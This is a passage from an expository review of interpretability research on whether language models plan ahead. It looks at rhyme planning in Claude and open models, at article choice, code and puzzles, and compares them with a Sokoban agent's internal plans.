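Anthropic has since returned to rhyme in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a different method. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the *Jacobian lens*, which needs neither a transcoder nor labeled examples. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in a hidden state at one token would change the model's final layer, at that token and at all later ones. They average this over a thousand text samples to get a matrix J. To read a hidden state h, they compute

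lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where norm is a rescaling step and W is the model's own output layer, which turns a final state into a score for every token. The result is a ranked list of the words that h tends, on average, to make the model write sooner or later.

One of their examples is a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The researchers swapped the amounts of the "fight" and "light" directions in the hidden states and left the rest of each state unchanged. This time the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "light".

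As with "like" in the carrot couplet, changing the planned word changed an earlier word to fit. "Morning" leads into "light" much better than "coming" does. But this intervention is less precise, because the exchange covered every token and not only the newline. The "light" direction was therefore present on the token just before "morning" and could have promoted that word by simple association. The example supports the claim that the planned word influences the wording, but it can't show that the model stored its plan at the newline.

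Gurnee and colleagues provide more systematic evidence. On a set of poetry prompts, they compared three methods for reading, at the newline, a word that the model should be working towards. The Jacobian lens did substantially better than the logit lens, which applies the output layer directly to a hidden state. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing. It is trained to match the model's next-token prediction, and the token after a line break carries little information about the rhyme at the end of the line. A method trained on next-token prediction can therefore miss a planned word that is present in the hidden state.

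The carrot couplet reappears in a test of automated auditing, in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote both lines. An AI investigator judged four claims about the model's planning, using readings of its hidden states. The investigator did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with natural-language autoencoders, which translate hidden states into sentences. This shows little more than agreement between two reading methods, because the correct answers came from an earlier study that used the same autoencoders. The couplet had also been public since March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training and remembered its last word.

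All of this work on Claude comes from Anthropic, and the two main papers share several authors, including Lindsey and Gurnee. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on the same models because Anthropic does not release their weights, so they have used open models, with mixed results. Maar and colleagues describe planning circuits that resemble those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, while Ma and Rui can read the upcoming rhyme at the line break but find that it seldom drives what the model writes.

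## Do open language models pick their rhymes early?

Most open language models don't seem to choose a rhyme word before they start the second line. They retrieve the sound of the first line's last word when they are well into the second line. Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B also copy the rhyme sound to the newline position, where Claude 3.5 Haiku represented its candidate rhyme words. Researchers disagree about how much the upcoming rhyme influences the words before it, partly because they tested this differently.

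Three groups published tests on couplets in 2026. Qwen3, which all three studied, is a family of open models from Alibaba.

| | Maar and colleagues | Ma and Rui | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 23 versions of Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3, with 1 to 32 billion parameters | 14 models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion | five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion |
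| First lines | 1,050 | 1,200 for the probes, five pairs for patching | 985 |
| Intervention | adding the average difference between two groups of rhymes at one token | replacing hidden states | weakening and strengthening features for rhyme sounds |
| Test of whether the earlier words suit the rhyme | yes | no | yes |

### Changing the rhyme

Maar and colleagues sort words into rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "night". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each of ten families. They used 85 lines from each family to calculate the steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. For each test line, a model wrote the second line 50 times without steering and 50 times with the vector for another family added at a single token.

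In nearly every model, the steered lines ended on the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered lines ended on the correct one. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly even without steering. Given the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

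Hanna and Ameisen made a narrower edit. They found that Qwen3 represents a rhyme such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and added, at seven times their normal strength, the features for a rhyme from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets. This is a larger effect than it sounds, because the 14B model rhymes correctly only about 60% of the time without steering. The edit also probably left part of the old rhyme in place, because their automatic search misses many rhyme features.

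These results don't show that the model picks its rhyme early. The last word of the first line determines which sounds count as a rhyme, and an edit there can make the rest of the network process "wing" as if it were "light". A model that worked out the rhyme only at the end of the second line would still use the edited sound and match it. To tell early choice from late choice, researchers have to find out where the rhyme information is when the second line begins, and whether the words in the middle of that line prepare for the rhyme.

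### Which models use the newline?

Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the rhyme word from the hidden state at the newline, at the last word before it, and at the tokens after it. They used 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the first lines and each model completed the couplets, so the probe's label is the rhyme word the model produced.

The rhyme word comes eight tokens after the newline on average. At that distance, Ma and Rui's probes on ordinary text no longer added anything, but their newline probes on couplets did far better. This shows that couplets differ from ordinary text, but not that the model has chosen a word, since a probe can learn that "fright" often leads to "night". The probes on the first line's last word already did well in the early layers, which Ma and Rui attribute to the network representing that word from the start. A fairer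 baseline would be a classifier that sees only that word.

To test whether the newline is special, Ma and Rui subtracted the probe's accuracy at the first token of the second line from its accuracy at the newline. In Gemma 3, the largest gap rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the gap was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters but clearly positive in the largest models. So bigger models have more rhyme information at the newline, but it might be there only because the newline attends to the word before it, and the models might not use it afterwards.

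Activation patching tests whether the models use this information. Ma and Rui used pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". The table shows how often the second line switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the hidden state at every layer with the one from the other first line.

| Model | Switched rhymes, last word replaced | Switched rhymes, newline replaced |
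|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B uses the rhyme information at the newline, although probes can also read the rhyme there in the largest Qwen3 and Llama models. When Ma and Rui replaced Gemma 3 27B's activations one layer at a time, the last word affected the rhyme in the early layers but stopped doing so around layer 30. The newline began to affect the rhyme at about the same depth, and its effect peaked at layer 33, where 63% of rhymes switched. This is consistent with the model moving the rhyme information from the last word to the newline. The 63% comes from five pairs of lines with 20 samples each, and individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. A cross-check with steering vectors, on many more lines, gave the same pattern in all three of the largest models.

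Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, the units that copy information between tokens. Replacing any single head's output at the newline did nothing, and replacing the three heads that attended most strongly to the last word did almost nothing. With five heads, 46% of rhymes switched. They then isolated the route more strictly:

1. They ran the "fright" line with only the last word's state replaced, and recorded what the five heads then wrote to the newline.
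2. They ran the untouched "fright" line again and inserted only those recorded outputs.

Any effect in the second run must have travelled from the last word through those heads to the newline. The rhyme switched in 57% of cases, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect.

Maar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the newline by steering. Steering at the newline worked well only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and it failed in Llama 3.1 8B. Sparse autoencoder features are consistent with this difference. In Gemma 2 9B, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active on the last word of the first line and on the newline after it, but not on the newline after the second line, where no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the rhyming words but not on the newline.

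Size doesn't explain which models use the newline, since Gemma 2 9B does and Llama 3.1 70B doesn't. Tokenization alone doesn't explain it either. Gemma models split the comma and the line break into two tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama 3 merge them into one, but Gemma 3 12B doesn't use the newline. Ma and Rui leave open what makes the 27B model different.

Even Gemma 3 27B evidently doesn't depend on the newline alone, since it can also get the rhyme from the last word. When Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to either one, the model still rhymed well. It failed when they blocked both.

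Gemma's activations at the newline also seem to encode mostly a rhyme sound, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular words in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Maar and colleagues tried steering at the newline towards either "night" or "light", two words in the same rhyme family. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and at most 50% in Gemma 3 27B, a weaker effect than steering between families. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning a specific word may emerge in larger models. It is also possible that their steering vectors, built from only a handful of prompts, were too crude to separate the two words.

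Smaller models show no sign of using the newline. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Strengthening a rhyme-word feature at the newline made the model write that word immediately, as the first word of the line, in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end of the line stayed the same. Jacopin then replaced the newline state at every layer with the state from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This method doesn't depend on finding the right features, so poor feature-finding can't explain the null result. Jacopin calls the null result a "boundary condition" on the Claude result, not a refutation.

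These experiments are easy to misread. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researcher, originally reported that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B have a "planning site" like Claude's, because steering worked at exactly one token. But that token was the last one in the prompt, directly before the rhyme word, where a feature can push the model towards a word without any planning. The corrected version says that steering at the newline has no effect in these models.

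### Looking back near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen3 arrives at a rhyme. They selected up to 100 couplets per model in which the model had rhymed correctly, and made attribution graphs that start from the rhyme word. In the larger models, a common circuit appeared:

1. The model begins the second line with little sign of planning.
2. Partway through, features become active that normally respond shortly before the end of a line of verse.
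3. These cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line, where end-of-line features mark the place to look.
4. The rhyme-sound features there activate similar ones in the second line, which stay active until the model writes a word with that sound.

In the published example, the first line ends in "stayed" and the second is "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The features for an approaching line end became active about halfway through the second line.

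The researchers tested the circuit by changing its parts. Suppressing the end-of-line features on the first line cut the rhyming rate to below 20% in all but the smallest model, on couplets the models had always rhymed correctly before. Suppressing the features for an approaching line end did the same. Strengthening them early in the line made the models rhyme more than two tokens too soon, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Moving the attention of five heads away from the end of the first line also reduced rhyming, but by less, so other heads probably contribute.

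Maar and colleagues saw similar timing in Gemma 2 9B, even though it uses the newline. Two of its attention heads look at the last word and the newline throughout the second line, but they affect the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end. To measure their importance, the researchers took a line about a brick house that the model had continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When they steered towards "-ain" at the newline, the model preferred "sun and rain" to "every trick". The difference between the scores for the first words of the two endings was −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it. Giving just these two heads the outputs they had under steering, with no steering elsewhere, moved the difference to 4.61. The share of the steering effect they reproduced is therefore

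(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 89%

Across the four couplets they analysed this way, the share ranged from 59% to 93%.

### Does the line prepare for its rhyme?

If a model picks its rhyme early, the middle of the line should lead up to it. Maar and colleagues tested this by removing the last word from a second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and having the model complete it without the first line. The model then had no rhyme to match, so if it still tended to write an "-ick" word, the wording of the line itself must have favoured that ending.

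In every model, the regenerated word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than it fell into other families by chance. When the researchers had steered a line towards a rhyme family, the regenerated word belonged to that family about as often as for ordinary lines. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is a "universal mechanism", present even in models with a billion parameters.

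They also measured how strongly steering changes the model's predictions along the line, with the KL divergence between two sets of next-token probabilities:

D = Σ p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) )

Here p(t) is the probability of token t without steering and q(t) is its probability with steering. Suppose there are only two possible words, and the model gives them 90% and 10% without steering but 20% and 80% with it. Then D is about 1.15. Maar and colleagues counted the share of positions where D exceeds 1, which was generally higher in larger models and in chat versions. A changed middle alone doesn't pass the third of the four tests.

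Hanna and Ameisen tested in Qwen3 whether the changed words suit the new rhyme better, with a different procedure:

1. The model reads the first line and writes a second line without steering (the original line).
2. They steer the model towards a new rhyme at the end of the first line, and it writes another second line (the steered line).
3. They remove the last word from both second lines.
4. They give the model the first line with each shortened second line in turn, steer it towards the new rhyme again, and let it fill in the missing word.
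5. They count how often that word has the new rhyme.

Steering changed the line's wording. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered line diverged from the original sooner than two random samples of the same line would diverge from each other. If the model had written the steered line to lead to the new rhyme, that line should be easier to finish with the new rhyme than the original is, but the model produced the new rhyme about equally often after both.

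Switching the steering off before the last word gave a similar result. After the steered line, the models returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases, so the steered wording had done little to commit them to the new one. After the original line, they returned to the original rhyme almost every time. Hanna and Ameisen don't treat this gap as good evidence of planning, because they had kept only couplets that the model rhymed correctly, so after the original line the model was in effect finishing its own line a second time.

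The two groups disagree on Qwen3, although both cut off only the last word. The main difference is that Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the second line's wording was the only clue to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering, so the circuit that looks back for the rhyme still worked. It could push the model to the new rhyme after either version of the second line and hide a small advantage in the wording. Their test is therefore less sensitive to slight preparation, but it would still probably detect a line built around its last word.

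The regeneration test could also give a positive result for a model that doesn't plan its rhymes. Suppose a model chooses its words without a rhyme in mind and ends the line as soon as a rhyming word fits. The missing word then always falls where a rhyme was likely, so the model would beat chance on regeneration, with or without steering. One could check for this by removing the last three or four words instead of one and testing whether the model still tends towards the same rhyme.

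### What a late look-back implies

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen3 plans forward in couplets but not backward. The rhyme features at the end of the first line count as forward planning because they cause the later rhyme. But they represent the sound of a word the model has already read. They limit how the next line can end but don't pick the ending, much as the current number in the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6 limits what comes later. This is a plan only if a rhyme sound can count as the planned concept. The typical Qwen3 circuit has no representation of a specific ending word like the "rabbit" that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented at the newline.

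A model that looks back at the first line only when it needs the rhyme could still have chosen the word early and stored it at the end of that line. The graphs would show this if the retrieved features represented a particular word, but in most Qwen3 couplets they represent sounds. A graph traced from the rhyme word also can't show what influenced the words in the middle of the line. Lindsey and colleagues had to trace back from "like" to find that "rabbit" had affected it. For Qwen3, the evidence against preparation comes mainly from the steering test, and it is weakest for the 8B and 14B models, whose results leaned slightly towards backward planning.

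In Llama 3.1 70B, Ma and Rui tested only where the rhyme information is and whether it affects the final rhyme. Their example prompts already include the first few words of the second line, and they didn't measure whether the rest of the line fit its final word. Llama may therefore prepare its lines by reading the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line, without using the newline. Claude stored its plan at the newline, but a model that stores nothing there could still be planning.

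### Planning a phrase ahead

Instead of picking the rhyme at the start or finding it at the last moment, the model might choose it a little before the end and arrange a short phrase around it. The couplet about the brick house looks like an example, since "rain" follows "sun and" far more naturally than it follows "every". In a small minority of Qwen3 couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific upcoming word that were active before the model wrote it, such as one for "night" that was active before "in the night".

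The researchers tested these features in prose, where no rhyme scheme would push the model towards the word. For each model, they took the ten words with the most such features and strengthened the features to three, five or seven times their original values while the model continued short fragments of children's stories. A program checked whether the continuation contained the word, and a Claude model judged whether the text was coherent up to that word. The researchers judged by hand, on 100 examples per model, whether the tested model had changed the preceding words to suit it.

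Steering towards "night" turned a story in which a girl "saw a cat and started to follow it" into one where she "saw a cat in the night". Steering towards "dream" produced phrases such as "recurring dream" and "American dream". Larger models more often wrote the steered word and more often adapted the words before it. But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of continuations met all three conditions, and strong steering often made models insert the word where it made no sense.

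Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the features promote stock phrases ending in the target word. This would meet their definition of backward planning, because a representation of "night" makes the model write "in the" first. But the planning would be on a very small scale, over two or three words that often occur together. They report high uncertainty about the mechanism. As with the words injected into Claude, steering can't show how often the model relies on these features when no one intervenes.

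## Do language models plan ahead outside poetry?

Language models do plan ahead outside poetry, but the strongest evidence is for planning one word ahead. Qwen3 14B writes "an" because it already represents "accountant", and interventions confirm the link. Some evidence suggests that a much smaller model sometimes prepares for a symbol several tokens away when it writes code. Studies of block stacking and path-finding examine longer plans and resemble the Sokoban work more closely. But the researchers did not edit the plans they read from the models, so nobody knows whether the models act on them.

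### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

A model needs some information about the upcoming noun to choose correctly between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen built three tasks around choices like this.

| Task | Text the model continues | Correct next word | Word that decides it | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | 458 |
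| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 360 |
| el/la (Spanish) | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo ("octopus") | 411 |

In the first task, 353 of the 458 examples need "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen therefore report recall for each word, meaning the share of examples needing that word in which the model wrote it. Every Qwen3 model had a recall above 0.8 on "a" and did well on "are". Recall on the less common words varied with model size.

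| Qwen3 model | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | zero, since they always predict "a" | fail |
| 4B | higher | just below chance |
| 8B | higher still, but below the 14B model | perfect |
| 14B | above 0.8 | perfect |

When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb, every model gave the right number, so the small models can subtract. When they choose the verb themselves, the small models write things like "there are 1 dog" because they don't use the answer one word earlier, when choosing the verb. Given the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number, while the 14B and 32B models often changed the number to agree with the verb.

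Attribution graphs suggested how the 14B model gets the article right. At "is", features for accounting are active. They strengthen features that promote the word "accountant", and these strengthen features that promote "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen wrote a rule that finds such planning features automatically. A feature counts if it is active on the last word of the prompt and either promotes the planned word directly or has that word in at least five of the ten passages that activate it most. They then intervened in two ways:

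- On examples the model got right, they set the planning features to zero. The probability of the correct article fell, but only where that article was "an".
- On examples the model got wrong, they multiplied the features by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply where "an" was correct, slightly more so in larger models. Examples that needed "a" hardly changed.

Hanna and Ameisen attribute the asymmetry to "a" being the usual choice, so the model needs the planning features mainly when it has to choose a different word. As a control, they changed randomly chosen features. Zeroing these features sometimes did harm, but boosting them never helped.

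Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which suggests that they have the mechanism but don't use it reliably. When these smaller models failed on an "an" example, far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded. In the 14B model, many of these features were active in both cases.

These results could arise simply because the direction for "accountant" resembles the direction for "an", so that strengthening one raises the other without any intermediate step. Hanna and Ameisen checked this by changing the planning features while freezing all the others, which left only the direct route to the output. Zeroing the planning features then did less damage, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other features, such as the ones that promote "an". In a separate experiment, steering with the planning features often made models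 write the planned noun but seldom made them write an article, as we would expect if the features favour "an" only where the sentence already calls for an article.

The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, in which case choosing "an" would just start that word. The is/are task makes this unlikely, because "is 1" is not a stock phrase, and the same interventions worked on the examples in that task that need "is".

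The Spanish task mostly failed. Recall of "la" never rose above 0.6 in any model, and interventions had little effect because few planning features were active. Those features responded to the English word for the object, although English nouns have no gender. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen3 is weak in Spanish.

This is the clearest evidence of backward planning in an open model, because a representation of the coming word changes the word before it in the way grammar requires. But the planned noun comes only two tokens after the hidden state that represents it, whereas the Sokoban probes decode some pushes 50 moves in advance.

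### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues ran a similar test on 23 open models without using features. They chose 20 nouns, half beginning with a vowel, and arranged them in pairs such as "eye" and "heart". For each noun, they wrote questions that suggest it as the answer. They computed steering vectors from the average hidden states near the end of those questions, as they had done for rhymes.

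Steering a model from "eye" towards "heart" made it answer "heart" more often. It also made the model write "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun appeared. The article shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. On questions that strongly suggested the other noun, steering raised the target answer's frequency only part of the way to its normal level. It worked better on neutral questions that either noun could answer.

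This experiment covers many more models than the one on Qwen3 but is less precise, because a steering vector contains everything that differs on average between two sets of questions. If the hidden state at the end of a question already represents the article, the vector would promote "a" directly, whether or not the model plans the noun. Maar and colleagues describe no check like the one in which Hanna and Ameisen froze the other features.

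They came closer to such a check in a small experiment with Gemma 3 27B. A typical question was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the model continued an answer that began "Now there". The answer was 1 for half of the 80 questions and 3 for the rest. They steered the model at the question mark towards the other answer.

| True answer | Correct verb without steering | Switched verb under steering | Switched number under steering |
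|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 52.8% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 9.4% | 9.0% |

When the true answer was 1, steering often changed "is" to "are" but never changed the number to 3, even though the number was supposed to determine the verb. When the true answer was 3, steering changed both, but rarely. On the question about the keys, it produced "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. The test set seems to have had ten questions for each answer, in which case this one question could account for nearly all of the 9.4% average.

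Maar and colleagues also put "is" into the prompt without steering, and the model never wrote "1". So when steering changed the number, the verb alone didn't cause the change. On at least a few questions, the steered representation seems to have influenced both the verb and the number. The researchers call the evidence suggestive.

### Planning in code

Programs often commit a writer to something several symbols ahead. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for this in Gemma 2 2B, using short Python exercises from a benchmark called Mostly Basic Programming Problems. They worked with sparse autoencoder features and counted a feature as planning if it met two conditions:

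1. *Future-token encoding.* When the researchers pass the feature's direction through the model's output layer, a token that the model will write later is among the highest-scoring tokens.
2. *Precursor influence.* Subtracting a multiple of that direction at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the answer.

If a feature encodes a later token but influences the output only immediately before that token appears, they call it improvisation. They leave a case undecided if the later token already appears in the prompt, since the model may be copying it, or if the intervention turns the output into nonsense.

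Testing every feature at every position would take too long, so for each token the researchers find a set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's original prediction. They discard those that don't promote any later token, then suppress the rest in groups of about 50 that promote the same token.

In one exercise the model has to sort a list of pairs by their second element, and it writes `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. Just before it writes the comma, a feature that promotes "1" is active, although the "1" comes eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program no longer passed its tests.

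Nainani and colleagues ran the procedure on 60 exercises that the instruction-tuned version of the model solves. They labeled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. They found only improvisation when they ran the same procedure on the carrot couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku had completed with "rabbit".

They then gave the 24 labeled exercises to the base version of the model.

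| Exercises | Instruction-tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 13 labeled as planning | 100% | 54% (7 of 13) |
| 11 labeled as improvisation | 100% | 100% |

The instruction-tuned model's perfect scores are uninformative because the researchers selected exercises that it solves. The base model's six failures are more informative because all of them were on planning exercises, which make up 13 of the 24. If the failures were spread at random, this would happen only about 1% of the time. Still, the planning exercises may be harder for reasons unrelated to planning, such as needing a less familiar formula.

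The base model also had planning features on these exercises, and Nainani and colleagues describe two ways it went wrong. On an exercise about tetrahedral numbers, whose formula is n(n+1)(n+2)/6, it had features for the "2" in the correct formula and for a minus sign that led to a wrong one, and it wrote the wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula. On an exercise that requires sorting digits, the base model aimed for "max" and had no competing plan to sort. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning helps a model choose between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan.

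These "competing plans" are two candidate tokens active at the same time, like "rabbit" and "habit" in Claude. The experimenters removed the bad candidate, and the model showed no sign of comparing the two.

The tetrahedral example also has two problems. The paper traces the plan for "2" back to the word "find" in the instruction to "find the nth tetrahedral number". A language model reads from left to right, so its hidden state at "find" can't contain anything about tetrahedral numbers. Suppressing a feature there may just have disturbed how the model read the task. The paper's appendix also gives the suppressed token as "1", not "2". Since "1" already appears in the prompt, the paper's own rule would leave the case undecided.

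The digit-sorting exercise is more convincing. The feature for "sort" is active in layer 17 of 26 right before the model begins `digits.sort()`, after it has read the whole task. Suppressing this feature made the model start a different program, which failed. But "sort" comes only about two tokens after the word the model is about to write.

The definition is looser than backward planning because it requires some token in between to change, but doesn't require the original tokens to have made the target more likely. It is also stricter because it requires an effect on the very next token, so it would miss a plan that the model stores early and uses only later.

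### Block stacking

*Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is the early study most similar to the Sokoban probes. It used Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which a player moves coloured blocks one at a time from a starting arrangement of piles to a goal arrangement. The model reads both arrangements as text and fills in the blanks in a list of steps. Picking up a block ("pick up white") and putting it down ("stack white on the table") are separate steps, so the longest puzzles, with six steps, involve moving three blocks.

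Men and colleagues fine-tuned two open models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna, on optimal solutions. The models then solved 61% and 63% of the six-step puzzles with six blocks. For the analysis, the researchers kept 400 puzzles that the models had solved.

The researchers trained probes on the hidden states at each layer, for each part of the prompt. One set of probes predicted which block was currently above and below each colour. The other set predicted the answers for all six steps, but was scored only on the steps still to come. At the first step, a linear probe on Llama 2 predicted the answer to the sixth step with an accuracy of 0.51. Accuracy was higher for nearer steps, and it rose for any given step as the model got closer to it. Non-linear probes showed the same trend.

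An accuracy of 0.51 is far above the 0.17 expected from guessing among six colours. But Men and colleagues report no baseline that uses only the puzzle's text, and such a baseline might do fairly well. Each test puzzle has a single shortest solution, and some answers are easy to narrow down because the last block has to end up on whatever lies beneath it in the goal.

The small amount of data is another concern. The probes read states with thousands of numbers, but only 320 of the 400 puzzles were available for training. By comparison, Bush and colleagues' smallest probes had 160 weights. With 80 test puzzles, a score of 0.51 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The published scores are also maxima, which tends to inflate them.

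Men and colleagues intervened on the model's attention, not on the decisions that their probes had read. They blocked attention to the colours in all earlier steps, then made one step visible again and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. With only the second step visible, the probability of the correct sixth answer rose by 0.24. Recent steps generally helped most. The researchers take this as causal proof that the model looks ahead, since a greedy model would prepare only for the next step.

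The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. Hiding the earlier steps would also hurt a model that doesn't plan ahead, because it needs to know which blocks it has moved to tell where they are now. The paper's other main finding is that the model draws mostly on the goal and recent steps when it chooses a colour, which also fits a model that works out each move as it comes.

### Paths and grammars

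In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch. They measured how much information early hidden states share with later ones, without using probes.

Hidden states are too large for this to work directly, so the researchers first compress them. An auxiliary network called a vector-quantised variational autoencoder learns a limited set of codes and assigns one to each group of hidden states, choosing codes from which it can roughly rebuild the originals. The researchers then count how often each pair of codes occurs together and compute the mutual information:

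I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log( p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) )

Here p(a, b) is how often codes a and b occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs overall. If each group has two equally common codes, the mutual information is log 2, or one bit, when knowing one code always reveals the other, and zero when the codes are unrelated.

The researchers use two summaries, A and B, to measure how far ahead a model prepares. A summarises everything the model computed while reading the prompt, except in its last layer. B summarises the last-layer state from which the model picks a particular later token. The researchers divide each value by the largest in the same comparison, so only the shape of the curve matters.

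How the shared information changed from token to token depended on the task. On sentences from an artificial grammar, where local rules largely determine the next token, it fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token. A larger model with 0.3 billion parameters showed the same rapid drop.

The other task was path-finding. The model reads a list of connections between numbered points, in random order, and writes a path from point 1 to point 2. For the invented list "1 5, 8 2, 9 6, 5 8, 1 6, 9 2", both 1–5–8–2 and 1–6–9–2 are correct. Here the shared information stayed high for later points on the path, and on short paths it was higher for the second intermediate point than for the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, where the neighbouring point on the path is less uncertain.

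This resembles the way the Sokoban agent extends paths from its targets, but the measurement can't establish that the two processes are the same. As in block stacking, the prompt determines which answers are correct, so any good summary of the prompt will share information with every later choice. The researchers therefore draw conclusions only from comparisons and don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

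They also asked whether the model keeps track of solutions it doesn't use. Each puzzle has two correct paths and a decoy that shares no points with either. For puzzles the model solved, they computed how much information the prompt summary contains about the unused correct path, divided by how much it contains about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means the model represents the unused solution more strongly than the decoy. The table compares ordinary training with training to predict several tokens at once.

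| Training | Ratio, paths of 4 points | Accuracy | Ratio, paths of 6 points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens at once | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

The decoy serves as a baseline, which the block-stacking study lacked. The models distinguished the unused solution from the decoy clearly on short paths, but much less clearly on longer ones. Training on several tokens at once raised accuracy on the longer paths, but the researchers found no consistent difference between the two kinds of training.

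A model could get a ratio above 1 by representing every point on any route to the goal, without comparing the routes. The result is therefore evidence that the model represents several candidate paths, which is one part of search, but not that it evaluates them. The main experiments include no interventions, so they also don't show whether strengthening the representation of the other path would make the model switch to it.

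### Language models playing Sokoban

The most direct comparison would be to probe a language model while it plays Sokoban. One search of preprints found no study that does this, but it may have missed one, and it didn't cover mazes or other grid puzzles.

Recent benchmarks test language models' answers to Sokoban puzzles. *SokoBench* (2026) gives models the board as text characters and asks for a list of moves. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) tests models that can process images. Its "probes" are questions about the board, not classifiers trained on hidden states. They ask the model to name the object in a marked square, give the square's coordinates, predict the result of one move, or keep track of the board over many moves. The answers help identify which ability is failing when a model fails a level, but they can't show whether its hidden states encoded a route before its first move.

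## Do the two kinds of network hold the same kind of plan?

The two kinds of network probably hold different kinds of plan. The Sokoban agent represents a route, with a direction for each square that a box will cross. The language models represent an endpoint, usually one word or rhyme sound, and seem to work out most of the words leading up to it as they write. In both, interventions have confirmed that something the network represents early can control what it does later. Among the language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku is most like the Sokoban agent, and the open models that look back at a rhyme only when it is needed are least like it.

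| Property | Sokoban agent (DRC) | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What the network represents | a direction for every square on a path | one later word, rhyme sound or symbol |
| How far ahead | up to about 50 moves | often one or two tokens, at most about a line of verse |
| Where it sits | channels laid out like the board, which last from move to move | a feature at one text position |
| How it forms | fragments of path grow and change over several ticks | features become active within one pass through the layers |
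| Whether it shapes the steps in between | yes, those steps are the plan | yes for articles and in some of Claude's couplets, hardly at all in Qwen3's |
| Whether alternatives compete | rival directions suppress each other | several candidates can be active, with no known competition |
| One mechanism or several | one for all levels | different circuits for different tasks |

### A route and a destination

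Another player could use the agent's arrows to push the boxes onto the targets, after working out which box to move first. But a poet who knew that Claude planned to end on "rabbit" would still have to write the rest of the line. Hanna and Ameisen similarly criticize earlier research on language models, most of which looked for a goal inside the model but not for reasoning about how to reach it.

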